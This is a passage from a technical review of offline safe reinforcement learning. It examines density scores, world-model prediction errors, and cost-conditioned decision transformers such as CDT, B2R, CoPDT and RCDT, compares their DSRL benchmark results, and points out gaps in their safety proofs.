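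The condition also becomes easier to satisfy as the data get worse or the cost limit gets tighter, whereas a conservative condition would become harder to satisfy. Poorer coverage means a larger D, which lowers the threshold and admits more pairs. With D = 2, the threshold is 0.1 and the hazard passes in both cases. A stricter cost limit also lowers the threshold, and when κ is 0 every pair passes.

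The longer argument in the paper's appendix G.1 divides all pairs into low-cost and high-cost ones, and assumes that the policy's occupancy of every high-cost pair is at most κ/C_max. It then concludes that the policy meets the limit. A policy that rarely enters hazards does have a low cost, but the argument doesn't establish that a policy trained on the recordings rarely enters them. The appendix also infers that the occupancy of every low-cost pair is *at least* κ/C_max because occupancy is a continuous function. Continuity does not imply this. For example, a safe detour that the robot never takes has both a low cost and a low occupancy.

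Whether common states are safe therefore depends on the data. Han and colleagues list the method's reliance on density among its limitations. They argue that expert demonstrations concentrate in safe regions, but the DSRL recordings include reckless driving. In the twelve tasks they tested, the highest total cost of a trajectory ranges from 100 in PointGoal1 to 400 in CarPush2, while the loosest cost threshold is 80.

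Those are maximums, so a few terrible trajectories could coexist with thousands of safe ones. A policy that imitates all the recordings better indicates typical behaviour. In Han and colleagues' results table, such a policy has a normalised cost of 0.95 in PointGoal1, the illustrated task, and 1.97 in the harder PointGoal2. Typical behaviour is therefore just within the cost limit in the first task and at about twice the limit in the second.

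Kang and colleagues used density models to keep a learned controller where its training makes it reliable, an aim they distinguish from enforcing physical constraints. When they trained the models for the hopping robot and the lunar lander, they labelled by hand the points where an episode ended early, giving them a log density three standard deviations below the lowest in the dataset. These labels added information about failure that the density estimate did not supply.

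The cost labels in DSRL would allow something similar. Without them, density-based scoring penalises a rare but safe manoeuvre and gives a common violation a good score.

### How far can one trust imagined trajectories?

Even a well-chosen score depends on the world model's predictions. Suppose the decoder's prediction of the robot's position is off by 1 centimetre per step, always in the same direction. After 50 steps the error is half a metre, the robot's entire stopping distance in the braking example. The errors can also grow faster, because each wrong prediction becomes part of the input for the next one.

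*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes several ways to reduce such compounding errors but notes that none eliminates them. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments in which two offline methods used a model that predicted one step at a time. Their performance dropped clearly as the imagined trajectories grew from one step to five. A model that generated whole sequences at once reduced the error.

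However, world models can sometimes be useful for much longer than five or ten steps. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, found that a world model for the simulated HalfCheetah robot diverged after about 10 steps, but that its predictions stayed bounded when they added layer normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values. They also trained 100 models and ended each imagined trajectory once the models' predictions differed more than they did anywhere in the data. With both changes, imagined trajectories of 64 to 512 steps were useful for training on most of the tasks. These long trajectories worked much less well in ant mazes, where the data covered few routes. Navigating among hazards may be more like the mazes than like running in a straight line.

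For safety, the direction of the error matters as much as its size. If the predictions diverge, the imagined robot ends up in strange, low-density states, and the likely result is a false alarm, which is less dangerous than missing a real hazard.

*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) found this opposite error in Dreamer, a widely used type of world model that learns from images. The researchers generated 50-step imagined trajectories in four simulated control tasks. When a trajectory started from an unfamiliar state, the predictions tended to drift back towards situations common in training, whether or not the real system would have done so. As they drifted, disagreement among the models fell, but the gap between prediction and reality remained large. The paper describes the drift itself as a qualitative observation.

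In PointGoal1, a fault like this would make the model predict that a robot heading into an unfamiliar corner will return to its usual route. Every state on the predicted path would then have a high density, so a Lyapunov density model would find no low-density future state to factor into its estimate for the present. Nobody has shown that Han and colleagues' decoder has this fault. It has a different architecture, and its input is a list of sensor readings, not images. Berger and colleagues found that a standard model for that kind of input became unstable instead.

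A change in the environment can also make a world model wrong while its measured uncertainty stays low. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car, then added a slippery region where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. They tested the uncertainty measure that *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) had proposed for detecting unreliable imagined trajectories. The measure stayed low in the slippery region, and the car crashed into an obstacle.

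### Estimating the distant future directly

Some methods estimate occupancy without simulating each intermediate step. *Generative Temporal Difference Learning for Infinite-Horizon Prediction* (2020) trains a model to sample a state directly from the discounted future. This reduces the error that builds up over simulated steps, but the model learns partly from its own predictions, so errors accumulate during training instead.

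The most direct test of whether occupancy estimates get worse with distance is in *Geometric Time Score Estimators* (Venugopal, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They estimated how likely a policy is to reach a given state after taking a given action, which is closer to what a safety check needs than the overall density of the action. For a navigation task in a large simulated maze, they took 500 pairs of a current state and a goal, considered 16 possible actions for each, and used rank correlation to compare the estimates with the true occupancy. A correlation of 1 means the estimates put everything in the right order, and 0 means no relationship.

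| Method | Nearby goals | Distant goals |
|---|---|---|
| TMD, the best existing method for distant goals | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| CRL, equally good for nearby goals | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Venugopal and colleagues' method | 0.63 | 0.55 |

TMD learns a kind of distance between states, and CRL learns to tell real futures from random ones. None of the methods was a decision transformer, so the results cannot confirm Han and colleagues' claim. They do show that a method can estimate the near future well and the distant future poorly, even in a simple maze that the data covers well. The new method's small decline suggests that the problem depends partly on how the estimator is trained.

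### An experiment that would separate the causes

PointGoal1 runs in a simulator, so it would be fairly easy to find out which component is at fault. One could choose states some distance from a hazard, estimate the probability that the robot later enters the hazard after each possible action, and repeat this with one component changed at a time.

| Comparison | What a large difference would indicate |
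|---|---|
| Learned decoder or real simulator, with the same transformer and the same number of steps | The world model predicts the wrong states |
| 3 steps or 1,000 steps, both in the simulator | The window is too short |
| Transformer or ordinary network trained on the same recordings, both in the simulator for 1,000 steps | The transformer chooses worse actions than another imitator would |

If instead the learned decoder matches the simulator over 1,000 steps and the robot still enters hazards, then the estimate is accurate but the policy is dangerous, and a better estimator would not make it safer. One could also check whether high density correlates with a low measured chance of entering a hazard. If it does not, even with the simulator and full-length episodes, then density is the wrong score for this task.

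Han and colleagues' test of different windows is a partial version of this experiment. They kept the learned decoder throughout and measured the cost of the final corrected policy, which depends on the transformer, decoder, window and correction.

Measuring the true state occupancy on a real robot would risk accidents. A developer could still test the decoder on held-out recordings by feeding it the recorded actions and measuring how far its predicted states drift from the recorded ones after 3, 10 and 100 steps. This test leaves out the transformer's choice of actions, but it covers only actions that the behaviour policy took.

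## Does giving the model a cost target make it safe?

Rarity is a poor substitute for cost, which safety datasets such as DSRL record directly. In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that treating cost like reward was not enough. They computed the total cost still to come at each recorded step, added it to the model's input, and requested a low value at deployment. Their method, the *constrained decision transformer* (CDT), also changes the training data and the way the model chooses actions.

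### What the constrained decision transformer adds

The new input is the *cost-to-go*,

$$\hat C_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{T}c_{t'} .$$

The four-step recording from the second section had a cost of 1 at step 3 and none elsewhere, so its cost-to-go over the four steps is 1, 1, 1, 0. Each step now contributes four tokens instead of three, and the sequence begins 8, 1, s₁, 0.5.

At deployment, the user supplies a target return and a cost threshold. After each step, a program updates the cost-to-go in the same way as the return-to-go, by subtracting the cost just incurred. If each step in a hazard costs 1 and the threshold is 20, a robot that has spent six steps in hazards has a cost-to-go of 14. One trained model can therefore work with many thresholds, which most earlier methods could not do without retraining. But the cost must be measured at every step while the robot runs, which Liu and colleagues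 list as a limitation. The cost-to-go can also fall below zero. After 21 steps in hazards it is −1, a value that never occurs in training because recorded costs are never negative. The model therefore receives an unfamiliar input as soon as the robot exceeds its limit.

The original decision transformer outputs a single action for continuous tasks. CDT outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution, and a program draws the action from it. Training minimises

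$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(a\mid o)-\lambda\,H[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o)]\big],$$

where o is the window of tokens, H is the entropy of the distribution (higher when the distribution is wider) and λ sets how much entropy counts. The first term pushes the model to give the recorded action a high probability, and the second keeps it from becoming too certain. Liu and colleagues argue that a model with fixed actions is more prone to systematic errors, which then compound over an episode.

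Half the recordings pass the obstacle on the left (−0.8) and half on the right (0.8), but a normal distribution has only one peak, so it can't peak at both actions. The best fit has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.8, so its most likely action is still straight ahead.

With two targets, the user can also make requests that conflict. Suppose no recording with a cost of 20 or less earned more than 60, and the user asks for a return of 80 at a cost of 20. Ordinary training does not determine whether the model will give up reward or exceed the cost. Liu and colleagues add artificial examples to settle this in favour of safety:

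1. Pick a cost κ at random from the range in the data, and a return ρ higher than any recording achieved at that cost.
2. Among the recordings with a cost of at most κ, find the one with the highest return, τ*.
3. Add a copy of τ* with the same states and actions, but raise all its return labels by ρ − R(τ*) and all its cost labels by κ − C(τ*).

If τ* earned a return of 60 at a cost of 15, its copy for the request above starts with a return label of 80 and a cost label of 20, and ends with 20 and 5 left over. The model learns to respond to an impossible request with the best behaviour in the dataset that stays within the cost limit.

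### Five tasks, then thirty-eight

Liu and colleagues tested CDT on five tasks from Bullet Safety Gym with a cost threshold of 10. The table gives averages over the tasks, with the benchmark's reward scale multiplied by 100.

| Model | Reward | Normalised cost | Tasks over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer with a cost token | 86.4 | 4.42 | 5 |
| Full CDT | 83.0 | 0.72 | 0 |
| CDT without relabelling | 85.0 | 1.54 | 5 |
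| CDT with a fixed action | 86.0 | 4.55 | 4 |
| CDT without the entropy term | 82.5 | 0.74 | 1 |
| Imitating only compliant recordings | 71.0 | 0.39 | 0 |

Relabelling matters, since the model exceeded the cost limit on every task without it. Another test supports the explanation that conflicting return and cost targets cause these violations. When Liu and colleagues kept the cost target fixed and raised the return target, the cost of the version without relabelling kept rising past the limit, while the full model stayed within it.

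The benefit of a random action is less certain because the average cost of 4.55 comes mostly from one task, CarRun, where the cost was 17.53. The average on the other four tasks was 1.30. CarRun also accounts for much of the bare cost token's average. On that task, the model with the bare cost token earned more reward than the best recording, but its total cost was about 118 against a limit of 10.

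Part of the danger seems to come from recordings in the data that exceed the cost limit and earn unusually high returns. On two of the tasks, Liu and colleagues trained an ordinary decision transformer, with no cost input, before and after removing these recordings. The average normalised cost fell from 3.58 to 0.97, while the average reward stayed the same. In the edited data, a request for a high return mostly matched recordings that stayed within the limit.

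CDT did less well across all of DSRL. Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list its results for all 38 tasks, each averaged over three thresholds. Its average normalised cost was 1.06 on the 21 Safety Gymnasium tasks, 1.04 on Bullet Safety Gym and 0.80 on MetaDrive. CDT exceeded the cost limit in 17 of the 38 tasks.

The average of 1.06 combines 0.41 on the five Velocity tasks, which limit a robot's speed, with 1.26 on the 16 tasks that involve moving around hazards or boundaries. CDT exceeded the cost limit in 12 of those 16. A likely reason for the difference is that breaking a speed limit is visible in the present step, whereas a robot has to start avoiding a hazard well before any cost appears.

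Scores this close to the limit of 1 may land on the other side of it in a rerun. In *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CDT again on 17 of the Safety Gymnasium tasks and measured a similar average of 1.09. But PointGoal1 fell from 1.12 to 0.78, below the limit, and PointPush2 rose from 0.65 to 1.69, above it.

### A label to match

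With unlimited data and a perfect fit, a model with both targets follows the same reweighting formula as the original decision transformer, except that the condition is now a pair of totals:

$$\pi(a\mid s,g,c)=\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g,c\mid s,a)}{P_\beta(g,c\mid s)} .$$

Here g is the requested return and c the requested cost.

The careful-and-fast data consisted of 500 careful runs (reward 8), 350 successful fast runs (reward 10) and 150 crashes (reward 0, cost 1).

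| Request | Matching recordings | Chance of the fast action | Crashes at deployment | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 10, cost 0 | 350 | 100% | 30% | 7.0 |
| Cost 0, any reward | 850 | 41% | 12% | 7.6 |
| Reward 8, cost 0 | 500 | 0% | 0% | 8.0 |

As before, adding a cost target of 0 to a requested return of 10 changes nothing. Requesting zero cost without a return helps slightly, with the model crashing in 12 per cent of episodes compared with 15 per cent for the behaviour policy. Fast runs that didn't crash also had zero cost, so the model imitates them as well as the careful runs.

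Relabelling makes this case worse. If the user asks for a reward of 12 at zero cost, the best compliant recording is a successful fast run, so the artificial examples train the model to respond with the fast action. To guard against "lucky" recordings, Liu and colleagues remove rare outliers and match each artificial request with recordings sampled near the best one. But successful fast runs are 35 per cent of this dataset, so an outlier filter would keep them. Their analysis of datasets also assumes that some policy can reliably reproduce any recorded trajectory, so it does not cover the fast runs.

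The cost token would not work as a limit even in a task with no randomness. A target cost of 20 matches only recordings with a cost of exactly 20, not one that earned the same return at a cost of 5. The training loss compares predicted actions with recorded ones and has no term for the cost that the model's own actions would cause, so a steering error of a given size counts the same beside a hazard as on an open floor.

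A label for one episode also can't set a limit on an average. In the shortcut example from the first section, the threshold was 0.2, but every recording has a cost of 0 or 1, so none matches a request for 0.2. A request for 0 always gives the detour, although the best policy takes the shortcut one time in five. The user could reproduce that policy by requesting a cost of 1 in a fifth of episodes and 0 in the rest, but would have to work out the proportion.

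The requested cost can also become impossible to meet during an episode. Suppose a robot has used up its budget and is already too close to a wide hazard to stop in time. Its target cost-to-go is now 0, but every complete recording that passed through this state went on to incur some cost. No training example matches the request, so training doesn't determine the action, even though the robot should brake as hard as it can.

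In practice, the model may also respond only weakly to the cost token. Liu and colleagues found that actual cost rose and fell with the requested cost in their five tasks. But when Xue, Zhang and colleagues tried four return targets with four cost targets in PointButton1, CDT's cost changed a lot with the requested return and relatively little with the requested cost (*Adaptable Safe Policy Learning from Multi-task Data with Constraint Prioritized Decision Transformer*).

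As a precaution, Su and colleagues tried requesting a lower cost than the limit allows. In CarCircle, lowering the request to 70 per cent of the limit reduced CDT's normalised cost from 0.90 to 0.61. In a MetaDrive task with medium difficulty and medium traffic, the cost fell only from 1.92 to 1.85. According to the formula, the cost token can influence the action only if future cost still helps predict the action once the state and the return-to-go are known. If high returns and high costs nearly always occur together in the data, the cost token adds little information.

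### From a target to a budget

Su and colleagues argue that CDT is wrong to treat reward and cost alike, because cost determines which policies are allowed and reward only ranks those policies. A model can miss its return target without much harm, but it must stay within the cost threshold. Conditioning on the threshold also wastes data, because the model learns how to behave at a cost of 20 mainly from recordings with a cost close to 20, and there may be few of them.

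Their method, *Boundary-to-Region* (B2R), makes two changes to the data. It discards every recording whose total cost exceeds the threshold κ. It then shifts the cost labels of each remaining recording so that they all start at κ:

$$\hat C'_t=\hat C_t+\big(\kappa-C(\tau)\big)=\kappa-\sum_{t'<t}c_{t'} .$$

The second equality holds because cost-to-go is the total cost minus the cost already incurred. If the threshold is 20 and a recording's total cost is 5, its labels now run from 20 down to 15 instead of from 5 down to 0.

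This change turns the label from the future cost, which can only be known in hindsight, into the remaining budget, which the program can calculate at any moment from costs it has already measured. The new label means the same thing in training and at deployment. All compliant recordings now serve as examples for the same starting label. Future cost affects training only through the filter, which sets an upper limit rather than requiring an exact match.

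However, the filter still selects by outcome, so the problem of luck remains. Filtering the careful-and-fast data with a threshold of zero leaves the same 850 recordings, all with a cost label of 0. When asked for a return of 10, the model again takes the fast action and crashes 30 per cent of the time.

On DSRL, B2R kept the average normalised cost within the limit in 35 of the 38 tasks. The table compares it with CDT and with plain imitation of compliant recordings. Each cell gives average reward, then average normalised cost.

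| Tasks | Imitating compliant recordings | CDT | B2R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gymnasium (21) | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.42 / 0.73 |
| Bullet Safety Gym (8) | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.62 / 0.50 |
| MetaDrive (9) | 0.18 / 0.58 | 0.42 / 0.80 | 0.72 / 0.62 |
| Tasks within the limit | 31 of 38 | 21 of 38 | 35 of 38 |

Simply imitating the recordings that complied with the limit was enough to meet it in 31 tasks, so filtering probably accounts for much of B2R's safety. On Safety Gymnasium, the two methods have almost the same cost, but B2R earns a higher reward. The shift seems to contribute somewhat to safety, since costs rose in nearly all of the nine tasks where Su and colleagues removed it. B2R also encodes the order of the steps differently, and switching to the standard encoding worsened results in several tasks.

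Averaging over thresholds can hide a failure at one of them. In a MetaDrive task with easy roads and sparse traffic, B2R had normalised costs of 0.26, 1.08 and 0.81 at thresholds of 10, 20 and 40. Its average was below the limit of 1, but it exceeded that limit at the threshold of 20.

B2R failed in CarCircle1, CarCircle2 and AntCircle, with costs of 2.14, 1.90 and 1.36. Su and colleagues attribute these failures to the data, in which high returns go with high costs and too few examples show the precise control needed near the boundary. They also tested the effect of scarce data by training on random subsets of the compliant recordings, with a threshold of 10.

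| Task | 5% of compliant data | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 2.50 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| DroneCircle | 2.37 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| MetaDrive, medium difficulty and traffic | 0.33 | 2.57 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

B2R still worked in all three tasks with half the data removed, but not always with four-fifths removed. This matters because a stricter threshold makes the filter discard more data.

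### What B2R's guarantee assumes

Su and colleagues also prove a safety theorem. Let ĉ_t be the cost that the model implicitly expects at step t, C_max the highest possible cost of one step, and H the number of steps. The theorem assumes that the average absolute error of ĉ_t is at most σ, that the expected costs add up to at most κ − δ/2 for some margin δ, and that σH is less than δ. It concludes that

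$$\Pr[C(\tau)\le\kappa]\ \ge\ 1-\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(\delta-\sigma H)^2}{2HC_{\max}^2}\Big),\qquad \mathbb{E}[C(\tau)]\ \le\ \kappa-(\delta-\sigma H).$$

The assumptions already include most of what a user would want to establish, which is that the model's expected total cost is below the limit and nearly correct. The transformer outputs actions, not expected costs, so there is no ĉ_t to inspect.

The theorem also doesn't follow from its stated assumptions. If the threshold is 20, the margin is 8 and there are 1,000 steps, a model could plan a total cost of 16 but underestimate the cost of each step by 0.006 on average, making the true average total cost 22. The stated conditions can all hold, because σH is 6, but the theorem gives a bound of 18. The appendix avoids this case by also assuming that the errors average out to zero, which excludes consistent underestimates of cost, the error that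 matters most for safety.

For the probability of staying within the limit, the appendix shows that cost is at most κ + δ/2 in the favourable case, but then uses κ as the bound. In the example, κ + δ/2 is 24 and κ is 20.

Even at face value, the first inequality gives only a weak guarantee for long tasks. If the threshold is 20 and costs are at most 1 per step, the largest possible margin is 40, which corresponds to a plan with no cost. With that margin and a model that makes no errors, the formula still guarantees compliance in only 55 per cent of 1,000-step episodes, so the case for B2R depends on its experiments.

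### Choosing the return to fit the budget

With CDT and B2R, the user chooses the return target, and an ambitious target can override the cost token. Xue and colleagues' method, *CoPDT*, takes the cost threshold from the user but generates the return target itself. It can also work with several safety rules, using an extra network to recognise from an example trajectory which rule applies.

To generate the return target, CoPDT trains a second network on the recordings to predict the return-to-go from the state and the cost-to-go. The network outputs a normal distribution, since recordings with similar states and costs can have different returns. At each step of deployment, CoPDT draws candidate returns from this distribution and picks the one at quantile β_t. If β_t is 0.99, the chosen return is higher than 99 per cent of the candidates.

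The quantile falls as the robot uses up its budget:

$$\beta_t=\max\Big\{\beta_{\text{end}},\ \beta_{\text{start}}+(\beta_{\text{start}}-\beta_{\text{end}})\,\frac{\hat C_t-\hat C_1}{\hat C_1}\Big\}.$$

This formula has a maximum where the paper prints a minimum. A minimum would keep the quantile at its final value while any budget remained, which contradicts the description. Xue and colleagues usually set β_start to 0.99 and tune β_end. With β_end at 0.5, a robot that has used half its budget would have a quantile of about 0.75.

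The target now depends on the current state and the remaining budget, so a few disappointing rewards do not make it unrealistic. Xue and colleagues tested this on 26 tasks with thresholds of 10, 20, 40 and 80. CoPDT's average normalised cost was 1.11, compared with 2.19 for CDT, and it stayed below the limit in 15 tasks, compared with 7 for CDT. Its average reward was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.56. In PointGoal1, the cost fell from 1.71 to 0.56 and the reward from 0.67 to 0.36. A better choice of target therefore improves safety considerably but substantially reduces reward, and the average cost is still above the limit.

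The method also depends on which returns appear achievable in the recordings. In the careful-and-fast data, 500 zero-cost recordings have a return of 8 and 350 have a return of 10. The best-fitting normal distribution has a mean of 8.8 and a standard deviation of about 1. Its 0.99 quantile is 11.1, above even the lucky runs' return of 10, while its 0.2 quantile is almost exactly 8, which selects the careful action. The user can't tell from this distribution to choose 0.2, because the zero-cost condition excludes the recordings with crashes.

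### When can a model meet both targets?

Bai and colleagues extend Brandfonbrener and colleagues' theorem on return targets to pairs of targets. Let F_R(s₁) and F_C(s₁) be the return and cost requested from the starting state, and J_R and J_C the average return and cost that the model achieves. The theorem extends the earlier assumptions to cost, so ε now limits the chance per step of a surprise in the reward, cost or next state. The new condition is *joint coverage*: from every starting state, at least a fraction α_F of the recorded episodes have exactly the requested return and exactly the requested cost. Then, for some constant K,

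$$\mathbb{E}[F_R(s_1)]-J_R\ \le\ K\epsilon\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha_F}+2\Big)H^2,$$

$$\mathbb{E}[F_C(s_1)]-J_C\ \le\ K\epsilon\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha_F}+2\Big)H^2 .$$

The first inequality limits how far the return can fall below its target, which is what a user cares about. The second limits how far the cost can fall below its target, but a user cares about how far it can rise above it. If the target is 20 and the right-hand side is 3, the average cost must be at least 17 but could be 200. If the target is zero, the inequality always holds because cost cannot be negative, so even a robot that crashes in 30 per cent of episodes satisfies it.

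The appendix does not include the bound in the other direction. It contains the proof for return, but for cost it has only the statement that the proof "proceeds analogously". The missing bound follows from the same assumptions. A sequence of actions is *matching* if it produces exactly the requested pair when no surprise occurs, and p is the fraction of recorded episodes with that pair.

1. Surprises affect at most a fraction Hε of recorded episodes. In a world without surprises, the behaviour policy would therefore choose a matching sequence with probability at least p − Hε.
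2. The model multiplies the probability of each action by the ratio in the reweighting formula. Along a matching sequence, each numerator is at least (1 − ε) times the next denominator, so almost everything cancels and the product of the ratios is at least (1 − ε)ᴴ/p.
3. Without surprises, the model would therefore choose a matching sequence with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴴ(p − Hε)/p. Since p is at least α_F, this is at least 1 − Hε(1/α_F + 1).
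4. Surprises at deployment add at most Hε to the chance of missing the target.

The model thus achieves exactly the requested return and cost with probability at least 1 − Hε(1/α_F + 2). In the remaining episodes, the cost can differ from its target by at most H times the highest cost of one step, c_max. It follows that

$$\big|J_C-\mathbb{E}[F_C(s_1)]\big|\ \le\ c_{\max}\,\epsilon\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha_F}+2\Big)H^2 ,$$

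which limits overshoot as well as undershoot. So a cost target can work in principle, if the task is nearly deterministic and the data contain enough episodes with the requested combination.

These conditions are hard to meet. In the careful-and-fast example, a request for a return of 10 at zero cost has a joint coverage of 0.35 and a surprise rate of 0.3. The resulting bound on the excess cost is 1.46, which is above the maximum possible episode cost of 1. For a 1,000-step task with a threshold of 20 and a joint coverage of 1 per cent, guaranteeing an average excess of at most 2 would require fewer than one surprise in 50 million steps.

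Adding a cost target also reduces coverage. If 5 per cent of recordings have the requested return and a tenth of those also have the requested cost, α_F falls from 0.05 to 0.005 and the bound becomes about nine times looser. Bai and colleagues therefore conclude that requesting a high return and a low cost is unreliable when few episodes in the data have both, and they add terms to the training objective.

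## How can training make the model account for later danger?

A cost target labels a whole episode, and the training loss does not measure how much cost the model's own action would lead to. This can be estimated with a *cost critic*, a learned function that predicts the future cost of taking a given action in a given state. It can therefore score two actions differently even if neither has an immediate cost.

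### Carrying a cost back to the first action

Suppose the robot takes action a in state s and follows policy π afterwards. Its expected discounted cost satisfies the *Bellman equation*

$$Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',\,a'\sim\pi}\big[Q_c^{\pi}(s',a')\big],$$

where s′ is the next state and a′ the next action. The future cost of an action is its cost now plus the discounted future cost from the next step onwards. A network can learn this from single recorded steps. The training program computes the right-hand side with the network's current estimates and adjusts the left-hand side to match, a procedure called *temporal-difference learning*.

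Suppose a robot enters a corridor, drives on, rounds a bend and crosses a hazard, where the episode ends. Only the fourth action has a cost, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. All cost estimates start at zero, and each sweep updates every action using the estimates from the previous sweep.

| | Enter corridor | Drive on | Round the bend | Cross the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
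| After 1 sweep | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After 2 sweeps | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After 3 sweeps | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After 4 sweeps | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Entering the corridor now has an estimated cost of 0.729. The estimate for driving past stays at 0 if that action leads to no hazard, so the critic's estimates for the two actions differ three steps before any cost occurs. The estimate for entering also depends on what the robot does next, and would fall to about 0.36 if the policy turned back half the time after entering.

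A critic also helps when risky actions sometimes turn out safe by luck, and when the data contains few safe episodes. In the careful-and-fast data, 150 of the 500 fast runs crashed, so the critic estimates the fast action's expected cost at 0.3, whatever return the user requests. Because the critic learns from single steps, it needs recordings of the individual actions, including costly ones, but no episode has to be safe from start to finish.

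### Rejecting unsafe proposals

One option is to let the sequence model propose actions and the critic reject some of them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SaFormer*, do this at every step:

1. The transformer receives the cost limit and the remaining budget, and generates a range of plausible returns-to-go.
2. It draws one action for each of these returns.
3. The critic estimates the cost-to-go after each action, and a program discards every action whose estimate exceeds the remaining budget.
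4. The robot executes the remaining action with the highest return-to-go. If none remains, the transformer proposes a new batch.

SaFormer trains its critic to match the recorded cost-to-go by squared error, instead of using the Bellman equation. It also penalizes the critic whenever its estimate rises from one step to the next, since the remaining cost can only fall during an episode. Because the targets are recorded costs, they do not contain the critic's own errors about later states. But the critic predicts the cost of what the recorded robots did next, not of what the new policy would do. If half the recorded robots drove on from a junction into a hazard with a cost of 1, the critic gives reaching the junction a cost of 0.5, even if the new policy would always turn away. The published procedure also has no fallback for states in which every action exceeds the budget.

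Zhang and colleagues tested SaFormer on D4RL's walking robots, defining cost as the total torque applied to the joints. They set four limits for each of three HalfCheetah datasets, at the 10th, 20th, 30th and 50th percentiles of the recorded costs. SaFormer met 11 of the 12 limits. In nine settings that mixed mediocre and expert data from three robots, it met all nine limits with the critic and three without it. On HalfCheetah, the critic also lowered the return from about 11,400 to between 9,100 and 9,300.

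These tests show that the critic can keep a robot within a budget, but they are weak evidence that it can account for later danger. Torque counts against the budget at every step and depends directly on the present action, whereas a hazard counts only once the robot reaches it.

### Changing the labels

Learned values can instead replace the labels that the transformer trains on. *Q-learning Decision Transformer* (2022) does this for rewards only, in a way that resembles the backward relabelling that restored stitching in the example with two lanes and two exits. It labels each state with the recorded return-to-go or a critic's estimate of the achievable return, whichever is higher. The critic is CQL, whose values are in theory lower bounds on the true ones, so the new labels should not exceed what the robot can achieve.

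Relabelling cost is harder than relabelling return. A lower bound on cost is dangerous because it makes a state look safer than it is. The return and cost labels must also describe the same future. Suppose one route from a junction earns 10 at a cost of 5 and another earns 4 at no cost. Taking the highest return and the lowest cost separately would label the junction with a return of 10 at no cost, which neither route provides.

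Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Safe Decision Transformer with Learning-based Constraints*, introduce a constrained Q-learning decision transformer that relabels trajectories with learned values while weighing reward against safety. It outperformed several baselines on various safety benchmarks. However, the user must still request a return at deployment, and that return may not match the improved labels. *Q-value Regularized Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same criticism of the reward-only version and adds that that version's results often only equal those of existing methods. The paper instead puts the critic in the training loss.

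### Penalising cost in the loss

Bai and colleagues do the same for reward and cost together. Their method, RCDT, keeps the two targets of the constrained decision transformer (CDT) but minimises

$$-\sum_{\tau}\sum_{t}W_\tau\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t)\;-\;\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_r(s_t,\hat a_t)\big]\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_c(s_t,\hat a_t)\big].$$

Here o_t is the window of tokens, a_t is the recorded action and â_t is an action drawn from the model. The first term trains the model to imitate the recorded actions, with a weight W_τ that grows with a trajectory's return and shrinks as its cost passes a reference level. The second term favours actions with a high estimated reward. The third penalises actions with a high estimated cost, so if the recorded robots usually passed close to a hazard, it pushes the model to steer wider than they did.

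The penalty adapts during training:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\ \lambda+\beta(\hat J_c-\kappa)\},$$

where Ĵ_c is the critic's average estimate over a batch and β a step size. If the estimated cost is above κ, the penalty grows, and otherwise it shrinks.

However, Ĵ_c averages the remaining cost over states from all parts of the recordings, so it differs from the expected cost of a whole episode. If a policy incurs cost at a steady rate and totals 40 per episode, about half of that cost remains at the average state. Its Ĵ_c would therefore be about 20 even without discounting, and it would seem to comply with a κ of 20. Bai and colleagues rightly describe κ as a reference level for training, not a hard limit.

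They compared RCDT with CDT on 34 DSRL tasks. Each cell gives average reward, then average normalised cost.

| Tasks | CDT | RCDT |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Gymnasium, hazards and boundaries (12) | 0.45 / 1.48 | 0.49 / 1.24 |
| Safety Gymnasium, speed limits (5) | 0.79 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.24 |
| Bullet Safety Gym (8) | 0.61 / 0.77 | 0.63 / 0.68 |
| MetaDrive (9) | 0.40 / 0.95 | 0.69 / 0.71 |
| Tasks within the limit | 23 of 34 | 29 of 34 |

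RCDT's cost averaged 0.95 over all 17 Safety Gymnasium tasks, but like CDT's, its average cost over the 12 tasks with hazards or boundaries exceeded the limit. In CarCircle1, its cost was 2.14, higher than CDT's 1.78. In five of the 29 tasks where RCDT met the limit, its cost was 0.98 or 0.99, close enough to the limit that another training run might exceed it.

RCDT's strongest result came from training on poor data. When Bai and colleagues removed the 40 per cent of HalfCheetah trajectories with the highest returns, CDT's cost rose to 1.64, while RCDT's was 0.75. Both models earned the same reward.

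RCDT was also tested with its components removed in turn, but only on three speed-limit tasks. In the swimming task, the cost was 0.46 for the full method, 0.82 without the cost penalty and 0.30 for plain CDT. In this task, the penalty seems mainly to offset risk that the reward terms add. Nobody ran the same test on tasks with hazards, so it is unclear how much of the improvement there comes from the cost critic.

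### Learning which states are still safe

If no violation is acceptable, a critic can instead learn the test for feasible states from the first section, which uses the worst violation ahead and not the sum of costs. Zheng and colleagues brought this test into offline learning with a method called FISOR, which learns the value by repeating the update

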